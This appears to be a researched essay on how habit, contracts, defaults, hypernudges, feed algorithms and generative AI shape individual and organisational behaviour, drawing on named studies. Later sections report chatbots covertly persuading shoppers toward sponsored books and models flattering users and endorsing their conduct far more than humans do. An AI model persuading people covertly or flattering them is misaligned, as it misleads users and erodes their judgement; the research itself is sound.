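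### Habit, infrastructure and contracts

Habit can keep people using a technology in ways they disapprove of. Students told Aagaard that they ended up on social media during lectures without feeling they had chosen to, although they knew it was bad for their learning. Research on social media feeds has also raised the possibility that habits can outlast the feature that formed them.

People are forming new habits with AI at work. Leaving aside tasks common to most jobs, such as summarising, OpenAI found in July 2026 that 43.5% of work messages concerned tasks outside the user's occupation. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people come to use AI regularly for some of these tasks but not others. A marketing manager who gets used to analysing sales data with a chatbot may stop asking the analyst, and the firm may eventually stop employing one.

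By then the use has become part of how the organisation runs. Rost gives the example of the desktop metaphor. Its files and folders made personal computers easier for beginners to understand, and it later "hardened into infrastructure". People who would prefer another arrangement now have to work with software built around this one.

Anthropic is an extreme case of a firm that has reorganised around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If Anthropic wanted to go back to working by hand, it would probably have too few people to do the work, and later too few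 senior engineers who had started as juniors. But it has not tried to go back, and a company that sells AI has unusual reasons to use it heavily.

AI companies also have an interest in which uses become most common. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggests that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. If advertising comes to pay for much of the service, OpenAI will have a reason to design it for the uses that attract advertisers.

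Contracts make it expensive to change course before they expire. Suppose the translation agency has signed a three-year licence for an AI system at €30,000 a year. It owes the fee whether or not anyone uses the system, so another AI draft adds nothing to its costs, while paying someone to translate by hand does. If it has also promised its clients two-day delivery, it cannot relax its deadlines until those agreements end.

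A contract can also protect people from a structural effect. When American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023, they bargained with the major studios as a group, so a studio that accepted the limits did not have to fear that the other studios in the negotiations would ignore them.

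## Choice architecture: nudges, defaults and algorithmic hypernudging

One use of a technology can also become the most common because somebody made it the default. If a translation agency's software opens every job with an AI draft, a translator who prefers a blank page has to delete the draft first, and many won't bother. The software has not removed an option or changed anyone's fee. Behavioural scientists use the term "choice architecture" for how options are presented, including their order, framing and defaults.

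The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudging in *Nudge* (2008). They defined a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In one of their examples, a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

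Taking the cake off the menu would remove an affordance, because nobody could buy it. Moving it behind the fruit changes only what customers notice first, since everyone can still buy it at the same price. The distinction is less clear when a nudge works through effort. A subscription that renews unless the customer ticks a box is a nudge, but having to make a 40-minute phone call to cancel is a substantial obstacle, which Davis and Chouinard would classify as "discourage".

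Defaults can have large effects. Followers of *Nudge* often cite a 2001 study of American retirement plans. In that study, automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). Employees could join or stay out with or without automatic enrolment. The effort of doing the paperwork seems too small to explain the difference, given what a pension is worth. People may have put off the decision, or taken the default as advice.

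Nudges are an alternative to incentives as an explanation of an individual's behaviour. If someone's behaviour changes while their payoffs stay almost the same, payoffs don't explain the change.

### Nudges that follow the user

The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that large-scale data analysis had made nudges much more powerful. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, used that word for a nudge that is personalised and continuously updated from data about the person nudged. Google Maps is one of the examples, and it works as a loop:

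1. The app collects data on the driver's position and on traffic.
2. It predicts which route will be fastest.
3. It puts that route at the front of the driver's options.
4. It observes whether the driver takes it.
5. If the driver misses a turn, it calculates a new route. The company can also use the record of the journey to guide other drivers.

Yeung contrasted hypernudges with a speed bump, which slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car. A bump also affects only one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a company such as Facebook can change what millions of people see at once. Yeung's case against hypernudges is mainly legal and political, so the claim that they are "extremely powerful and potent" still needs measurements to support it.

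In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) asked what was new about hypernudges. Simpler nudges were already personalised. In one study, schools sent pupils text messages about applying for financial aid for college, and a short script chose each message according to whether the pupil had started, half finished or completed the form. Google Maps changes faster and draws on more sources of data. Mills concluded that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge.

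This makes the nudge harder to avoid. A driver who takes a speed bump fast is soon past it, but one who ignores Google Maps keeps getting new instructions until they comply or switch the app off. Mills compares this with an official who chases someone down the street after they decline to become an organ donor, asking whether they would donate just their kidneys.

Switching off a map is easy, but leaving a social network means losing contact with the people on it. Fifty prompts may also be hard to ignore even if each one is easy to ignore. Some hypernudges therefore probably fail Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. Mills notes that the speed bump is a doubtful case too, since ignoring it can damage the car.

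### How much nudges change behaviour

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic d is a difference between averages divided by the spread of the individual results:

d = (average with the nudge − average without it) / standard deviation

Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Mertens and colleagues reported an average of 0.43, but studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which inflates the average. They judged this bias moderate and kept 0.43 as their main result, although they estimated that the average would be 0.08 if the bias were severe.

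Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias to be severe. They fitted many statistical models of how results might have gone missing and gave most weight to those that best predicted the published data. The average effect size fell to 0.04. The estimate for nudges that supply information dropped from 0.25 to 0.00, and the estimate for those that help people follow through, such as reminders, dropped from 0.22 to 0.01. Nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, kept an estimated effect of 0.12, with a range from 0.00 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

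Both groups found that effects varied widely, so an average near zero does not mean that every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the corrections' assumption that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, and because 91% of published effects are positive, most of the harmful results would have to be unpublished. The published data also fit another explanation, that most nudges do almost nothing while a few do a lot. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the positive true effects average 0.26.

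The studies also measure very different things. The largest effect in the collection, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the dish got the same score, so scores varied very little, which made d very large. Replication Index puts the effect on calories eaten in the whole meal at about 0.80. It also questions whether portion size is a nudge at all, which is reasonable because a bigger portion lets the customer eat more for the same money.

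A complete set of trials avoids having to guess what is missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. They compared the units' randomised trials with trials published in journals:

| | Journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
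| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Small samples and selective publication together explain most of the gap. The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formulas, the measured effect in a trial that size must be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If a nudge really adds 1.4 points, the result is significant only when chance makes the measured effect at least three times the true one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were one-tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if its result wasn't significant. Without that selection, the journal average would be 3.9 points, which would close about two-thirds of the gap.

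Most of the remainder comes from differences between the nudges. Those in journals more often involved personal contact or a redesigned choice, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that averages like 8.7 points combine results that cannot be compared. The same objection applies to the 1.4-point average, but that figure at least includes nudges that failed. Because the comparison excluded defaults, the 1.4 points are best read as the effect of a better letter. Fourteen extra people per thousand is a good result for a letter the agency was sending anyway, but it is far below the 37 points in the pension study.

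### Can AI steer people better?

If Yeung is right, AI should steer people best when it knows a lot about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In some versions, the model received the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers also trained it on demographic and political details.

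Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence increased it more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For one model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Conversation added about 3 to 3.6 points over a 200-word written message. This gives the hypernudge idea some support, because a conversation is also a loop in which the model adjusts to each reply. But a nine-minute conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message, so the gain may come from the number of arguments rather than the adjustment. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) also reports on conflicting research, in which neither customised messages nor conversations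 did better than a single basic argument.

Donation studies have also found mixed results for personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a company with poor data might do better not to personalise.

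However, opinions do not reliably predict behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on a separate website, under their own names and email addresses. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group that talked with an AI about something neutral. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, the study could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and producing signatures, but it would be unsafe to assume that personalisation adds as little to behaviour as it does to opinions.

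Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly suggests that an ordinary nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours.

AI has also started to outperform professionals at persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Six months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give away part of a £1 bonus. People who talked with the AI gave nearly 15 pence more.

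The largest effect comes from a shopping experiment in which Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive afterwards. The researchers had labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
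|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, but the chatbot hid its intent | 40.7% |

The order of the options, the classic cafeteria nudge, made little difference here, but active persuasion had a large effect that the labels did not significantly weaken. Only 22% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

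The stakes were low, though. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, more than 60% took the dollar. People who hardly mind which book they get are presumably easier to steer than people choosing a mortgage. The chatbot also gave reasons, which moving the cake cannot do. If a reason was true and relevant, the customer learned something, and calling the result a nudge would misdescribe how it worked.

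### When an AI agent does the choosing

Some people now let an AI agent search a shop and choose a product for them. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position in the list had a large effect on the agents' choices, and that different models favoured different positions. An "Overall Pick" tag made an agent much more likely to choose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag, which the human shoppers in the e-book experiment paid little attention to, made it less likely. Citing other recent experiments, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* reports that agents may be more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people.

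These biases give sellers a reason to adapt. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers for a type of kettle, and a seller earns €10 on each one sold. Rewriting the product description costs €500 and makes an agent 20 percentage points more likely to choose this seller's kettle. The gain from rewriting is:

1,000 × share of customers using agents × 0.20 × €10

If 10% of customers use agents, the seller gains €200, too little to justify changing the description. At 25% the seller breaks even, and at 50% the gain is €1,000. Customers' use of agents therefore changes the seller's incentive, even if the seller has never used one. The best description can also change suddenly, because a new version of the model may respond differently to the same text. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* concludes that sellers will have to keep adapting their listings.

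### From steered individuals to a population

The direct effect of steering on a population depends on how many people it reaches:

change in the population = share of people reached × effect on those reached

If one adult in a hundred has a conversation that raises petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, signing among all adults rises by only 0.2 points. A letter that adds 1.4 points and reaches everybody has seven times the effect. The two figures concern different behaviours, so the comparison is rough, but reach is a serious limit on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to talk with the AI, and suspect that getting people to engage is the main bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. Defaults don't have this problem, because everyone who uses a product encounters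 them.

Reach alone does not close the aggregation gap, because the formula counts only the people who were steered. The nudge-unit trials do not close it either, because DellaVigna and Linos did not examine how a nudge affects people through the behaviour of others. Such indirect effects are probably very small in many cases. For example, a colleague's automatic enrolment in a pension plan gives other people little reason to save.

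Navigation apps are different because the drivers who follow them can together change everyone else's incentives. Suppose a side street takes 8 minutes and the main road 10, and an app sends 300 drivers down the side street, which then takes 12. A driver who has never installed the app now has a reason to stay on the main road. The app still fits the definition of a nudge for each driver who followed it, because it changed no prices and closed no roads, and the definition concerns only the incentives of the person nudged.

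Steering cannot explain behaviour that would continue without it. If the translation agency's software stopped opening jobs with an AI draft, some translators would go back to starting from a blank page, so the default explains their use of AI drafts. A translator with two days to finish the manual would still click the button to request a draft.

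## Social media as a precedent: what design changes did to users and organisations

Social media companies have repeatedly changed a design for hundreds of millions of people at once, so their platforms are the nearest thing to a test of whether a design can alter a whole population's incentives. Most of the research concerns individual users. There is less evidence about organisations, such as newspapers and political parties, and some of it comes from people with an interest in blaming the platform.

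### Lists of affordances

Around 2010, communication researchers began using affordances to describe what social media had changed without tying the description to one website. In *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics*, boyd (2010) derived four from the fact that online content consists of bits:

- **Persistence:** systems record what people write by default.
- **Replicability:** anyone can copy it, and the copy is identical to the original.
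- **Scalability:** a post can reach a very large audience, although few posts do.
- **Searchability:** people can find it by searching.

Jeffrey Treem and Paul Leonardi published a similar list for workplaces in 2012: visibility, persistence, editability and association. Suppose an engineer answers a question on a company forum. Colleagues who weren't involved can see that the engineer knows the subject (visibility) and who asked the question (association). The answer will still be there next year (persistence), and the engineer can correct it (editability).

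Both lists describe a whole class of technology, which limits what they can explain. Facebook posts were persistent and searchable both before and after the company changed its ranking in 2018, so neither property can explain anything that changed that year. The lists also cover which actions became easier, but not how much easier. *Differential social media affordances* goes further by comparing what different platforms offer social movements, which need to make public claims, build a shared identity and mobilise people.

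### From star to heart

Bucher and Helmond (2017), in *The Affordances of Social Media Platforms*, call the affordances in such lists "high-level" and contrast them with "low-level" ones, which belong to particular buttons and screens. Their main example is from November 2015, when Twitter replaced its star button, which marked a tweet as a "favorite", with a heart, which marked it as a "like".

When Twitter replaced its star button with a heart, the button still did the same thing. But an earlier study had identified 25 reasons for pressing the star, including agreeing with someone, saving a tweet for later and keeping up a relationship. The heart suited some of these badly, and one user said they were now "too scared to favorite in case somebody gets the wrong idea". Twitter had changed the signifier but not the affordance. It had also changed what a click would mean to other people, which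 is closer to mediation. Bucher and Helmond's evidence comes mostly from users annoyed enough to post complaints, so it does not show whether people clicked less.

The more useful part of their analysis concerns advertisers. The button affords users a way to show approval and advertisers a way to measure it. Twitter used likes and other interactions to predict how well an advertisement would do, which affected its price. In February 2016 Twitter also began ordering the timeline partly by popularity. Strangers' likes then influenced how many people saw a post, which changed what people gained from posting even if they never used the button themselves.

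### Learning from likes

If likes are a reward, people should learn to post whatever earns them. The psychologist William Brady and three colleagues tested this in 2021 with 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. People whose expressions of outrage had earned more likes and shares tended to express more outrage later. A run of infuriating news could produce the same pattern by giving people more to be angry about and a more receptive audience, so Brady's team also ran experiments in a simulated Twitter where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to choose the kind of post that earned more likes.

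This is evidence that individuals respond to the incentive of approval. A political party with a social media team can learn faster what earns approval, because it pays someone to compare the numbers.

### Switching the feed on and off

Ranking also affects readers. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. This does not establish that feed algorithms hardly matter politically.

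Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that the Meta study had tested only half of the question. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. These are the differences from people who kept the feed they already had, in percentage points:

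| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

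All the effects in the first column, but none in the second, are statistically significant. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. It did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded what each feed would show them. A post in the algorithmic feed was 2.9 points more likely to be conservative, 5.9 points more likely to come from a political activist and 15.5 points less likely to come from a news organisation than a post in the chronological feed. People who had been switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. A chronological feed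 shows posts from accounts the user follows, so those activists would still appear after the user switched the algorithm off. In these participants' chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

This would explain the Meta result, since people whose feeds had been algorithmic for years would already follow the accounts the algorithm had shown them. But nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two columns cover different people, and the 1,206 in the first had mostly chosen a chronological feed over the platform's default. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that a trait such as wanting to be in control might. The effects also seem to come almost entirely from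 Republicans and independents.

In a third experiment, published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues left X's algorithm on and used a browser extension to reorder posts. For ten days, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. This changed how warmly they felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which shows that ranking can influence partisan hostility. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from X's own algorithm over seven weeks, perhaps because it moved many kinds of post at once.

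### What parties and publishers told Facebook

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the change using internal documents leaked to the Wall Street Journal. Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment 30 points, then applied multipliers for how well people knew each other.

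Suppose a party can publish either a picture of a new playground or an attack on its opponent. The numbers here are invented, and the multipliers are left out:

| | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5 points) | Significant comments (30 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 200 | 0 | 5 | 350 |
| Attack | 40 | 20 | 30 | 1,040 |

If each response counts once, the playground post leads by 205 to 90. Under the points system, the attack post scores three times as much as the playground post. If ranking followed the points, Facebook had changed the party's incentive, even though both posts were as easy to write as before. This happened without any misuse, and the formula worked as its designers had specified.

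Publishers and political parties told Facebook that the change rewarded divisive and negative posts. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in an email that the most divisive material was doing best and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking it, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. An internal report from April 2019 said that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents but that "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

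These statements are unusually direct evidence of a motive, and the Polish team gave a number, but they are still testimony. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, which had just fallen, and a party whose messaging has become hostile may prefer to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own behaviour, relayed by Facebook's researchers.

The publishers' losses are better documented. Between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. We can't tell how much of the fall would have happened without Facebook's change, because there is no comparison with similar publishers that it didn't affect.

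### What outsiders measured

A Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021) checked the Polish parties' complaints against data from Sotrender, a social media analytics firm. Before 2018, both positive and negative posts by Polish parties had done well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to attract many shares. This roughly fits what the parties said about which posts were rewarded, but their own behaviour fits their account less well. The opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere.

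Wider comparisons leave the same gap:

- Klinger, Koc-Michalska and Russmann (2023), in *Are Campaigns Getting Uglier, and Who Is to Blame*, coded 14,293 posts by parties in 12 countries and found more negative campaigning in the 2019 European elections than in 2014. But the 2015 migration crisis also fell between those dates.
- Baranowski and Kruschinski, in *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, found that parties posted fewer negative messages than positive or neutral ones, although the negative ones attracted more shares. If the incentive was strong, many parties were resisting it.
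- Local Republican parties in the United States began to draw much more engagement than Democratic ones near the end of 2018. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes one of the researchers as saying that nobody can establish the cause without the algorithm. The delay of most of a year after the announcement is also awkward.
- Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied posts from pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They report that the 2018 change increased the political share by shrinking non-political content. Their data show what was available to these people, not what appeared in their feeds.

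For 2018, there is fairly good evidence that negative posts got more engagement. There is only weak evidence that parties and publishers changed their output as a result, because hardly anyone recorded what the same organisations were publishing where the algorithm did not apply.

Newspapers allow such a comparison because they also appear in print. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compares German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions to study two earlier changes, in December 2013 and August 2014, when Facebook began to favour high-quality news. Relative to their print editions, the newspapers increased their posts about substantive political issues by about 30%. The range of political viewpoints also widened, chiefly because the papers gave more coverage to the previously neglected Left Party. The newspapers responded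 to what the ranking favoured, arguably for the better.

Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, studied a change in the other direction, Facebook's announcement on 19 July 2022 that it had reduced the amount of political content in feeds. Shen compared American newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines of the same articles, scoring each for phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. In the three weeks before the announcement, each unit of slant in the print headline was associated with a gap of 0.71 units between the post and the headline. In the three weeks after, the gap was 0.41. Neither emotional tone nor the number of posts changed. Average views per post fell by about a quarter, but readers who saw a post were as likely to engage with it as before, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is an unlikely explanation.

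The safest conclusion from this result is that editors reworked political headlines less once doing so earned less attention. In another regression in the same paper, the slant of a post for each unit of slant in the print headline rose from 0.34 to 0.63 units. Posts came to resemble print headlines more closely, which meant more slant online when the print headline was strongly slanted. The scoring is crude. A New York Times post about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored as strongly left-leaning, while the print headline, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored as neutral. Shen's larger estimate, that removing the algorithm's extra weight on slant would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, comes from a model of how outlets compete for views, and nobody has observed such a removal.

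Even so, these two studies are the best evidence here that a design change altered what organisations do. Both found a response within a fairly short time, and both had a comparison group, though an imperfect one. The print edition, for example, comes from the same newsroom, so habits learned online could spread to it and make the measured effect too small.

### What an experiment on single users cannot detect

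None of this would have appeared in the X or Meta experiments. Let Y(a, b) be some outcome for one reader, where a is that reader's own feed and b is everyone else's, with 1 for algorithmic and 0 for chronological. The effect of moving everyone to an algorithmic feed has two parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of giving a reader an algorithmic feed instead of a chronological one when everyone else's feed is already algorithmic. An experiment that randomises individual users estimates roughly this effect. The second term is the effect of everyone else's algorithmic feeds on a reader whose own feed is chronological.

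Suppose that when everyone has a chronological feed, 20% of the political posts a reader sees are attacks. When everyone else moves to algorithmic feeds, parties write more attacks, and the share in the reader's chronological feed rises to 30%. Moving the reader to an algorithmic feed as well raises it to 32%. An experiment that switches only this reader's feed, after everyone else has moved, would measure an effect of 2 percentage points, although the full effect of moving everyone is 12.

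The people in the Meta study who received chronological feeds were still reading posts from publishers and parties that had spent more than two years adapting to the 2018 change. Changing a few thousand feeds gave those publishers and parties no reason to write differently. A null result in such a study is therefore compatible with a large structural effect, but is not evidence for one.

The second bracket can also reach people who do not use the platform. If a party did change its policies to do better on Facebook, voters without an account got those policies too. Parties also could not easily opt out. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for Poland's left-wing Razem party, told the Post that the party had tried short videos and posting in groups instead of attacks, with little success. She said that even most of the party's own voters never saw the milder posts.

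### From feeds to AI

The experiments on AI persuasion have the same limitation. When Hackenburg's team measured how much a conversation with a chatbot changes one person's opinion, everyone else's conversations did not change, and no campaign or newspaper had adapted to such conversations. Estimating the second bracket for AI would require a change that affected one whole market at once but not a similar market, such as a model that became available in one country months before another.

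The finding about followed accounts probably extends to AI. Some choices people make while using a system continue to affect them after they stop using it. For example, if someone cancels a newspaper subscription because a chatbot summarises the news, the subscription stays cancelled when they stop using the chatbot.

Facebook's power over publishers is a poorer guide to AI's effects. One company ranked everyone's posts with one formula, so it could change the reward for a given kind of post overnight. An AI shopping agent has similar power over sellers, but most uses of AI have no central ranking. Facebook changed the reward for an attack but not the cost of writing one, whereas a language model mainly reduces the cost of producing something. What the product then earns depends on customers, employers and how many competitors have made the same saving. The newspaper studies show that organisations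 respond when rewards change, but not how they respond when costs fall for everybody.

Reversal may also be harder with AI. Facebook could reverse changes to its formula, and by October 2020 it had cut the weight of an angry reaction from five points to zero. From 2021 it also reduced political content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) records the effect on news organisations. The far-right Polish party Confederation, which had benefited from emotional posts, told the Post in 2021 that it had noticed little difference so far. The American newspapers, by contrast, changed their headlines within weeks, which cost them almost nothing. A translation agency that has dismissed its translators would need much longer to reverse that decision, even if the AI company tripled its prices.

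## What generative AI makes easy and hard: studies since 2023

Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. Since 2023, researchers have described many things it makes easier or harder. Cheaper production is only one of these effects, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| What generative AI offers | Example | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap text, images and code | Translating a program into another programming language | Records of single projects |
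| Conversation that feels like talking to someone | Confiding in a chatbot | Philosophical argument |
| Agreement and flattery | Hearing that one was right in a quarrel | Experiments with about 2,400 people |
| Delegation of whole tasks | Telling an agent to delete a user's account | One experiment with 73 students, a smaller study and a survey |
| A box that accepts any request | Asking for a tax letter in one's own words | Small studies of users' difficulties |
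| New powers for public authorities | Answering citizens' questions without hiring AI engineers | A classification based on earlier research |
| Help that other people cannot see | Having a chatbot write a pitch to investors | Untested theory |

### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a program that developers use to run code written in JavaScript. Its creator built it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to free the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program ever runs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner, Bun's creator, supervising:

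1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked through the rest, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Two further copies looked for errors in whatever one copy had written.
4. None of the code worked at first. More rounds of work removed the errors until Bun passed its whole test suite.

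When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, the copies kept undoing one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, with no time to fix bugs or add features, and writes that "we never would've done that."

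Rewriting Bun was always possible, but AI made it cheap enough to be worth doing. If, to use invented figures, a Rust version were worth $400,000 and three engineers cost $750,000, paying the engineers would lose $350,000. Paying for the AI would gain $235,000, minus the cost of Sumner's time.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and nobody tested the estimate that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year. The rewrite itself is easier to check. The programmer Willison (2026) looked inside a copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found a preview of the new Bun, with the names of 563 Rust files. The rewrite fixed 128 older bugs and broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which have since been repaired.

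Bun was also unusually easy to translate. Its test suite makes over a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check the new version. A firm without such tests could buy the same AI and still not know whether the translation worked. Most writing and pictures have no such tests either, so even when AI makes them easy to produce, someone still has to judge whether they are any good.

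### Output that sounds like somebody

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, proposes that generative AI has an affordance called "experience-as-real", meaning that it invites users to treat its output as if an agent with intentions had produced it, even if they don't believe the system is conscious. People are used to reading intentions into coherent replies, and they do so more when a system has a chat window, a synthetic voice or apparent memory. Klenk expects users to reveal more about themselves as a result and to defer too readily to what looks like the system's judgement. Some may benefit, such as a person too ashamed to tell anyone else about a problem.

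Klenk reports no measurements of this. The term "affordance" also fits awkwardly, because it means a possibility for action, and having an experience is not an action. Klenk describes something closer to mediation, or to Ihde's alterity relation, in which a person deals with a device somewhat as they would with another person.

A chatbot's output affords confiding, arguing and asking for advice. It also seems to offer some things it doesn't, and these are false affordances, like a glass door that looks open. For example, when a chatbot apologises and promises to do better, nobody has committed to doing anything.

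### Agreement and flattery

There is much better evidence that chatbots tend to side with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by a Stanford team including Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, compared 11 models with human advisers. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean summary of the version published in Science, reports that people endorsed the behaviour described to them 39% of the time and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. The team also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit posts in which most commenters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

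The team then measured what flattery does to people. In one experiment, participants chatted live with either a flattering or a less flattering model. The full results in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) give these differences, in points on the experiment's rating scales:

| Rating | Effect of the flattering model |
|---|---|
| How sure they were of being in the right | +1.06 |
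| How likely they were to repair the relationship | −0.51 |
| How likely they were to use the model again | +0.51 |
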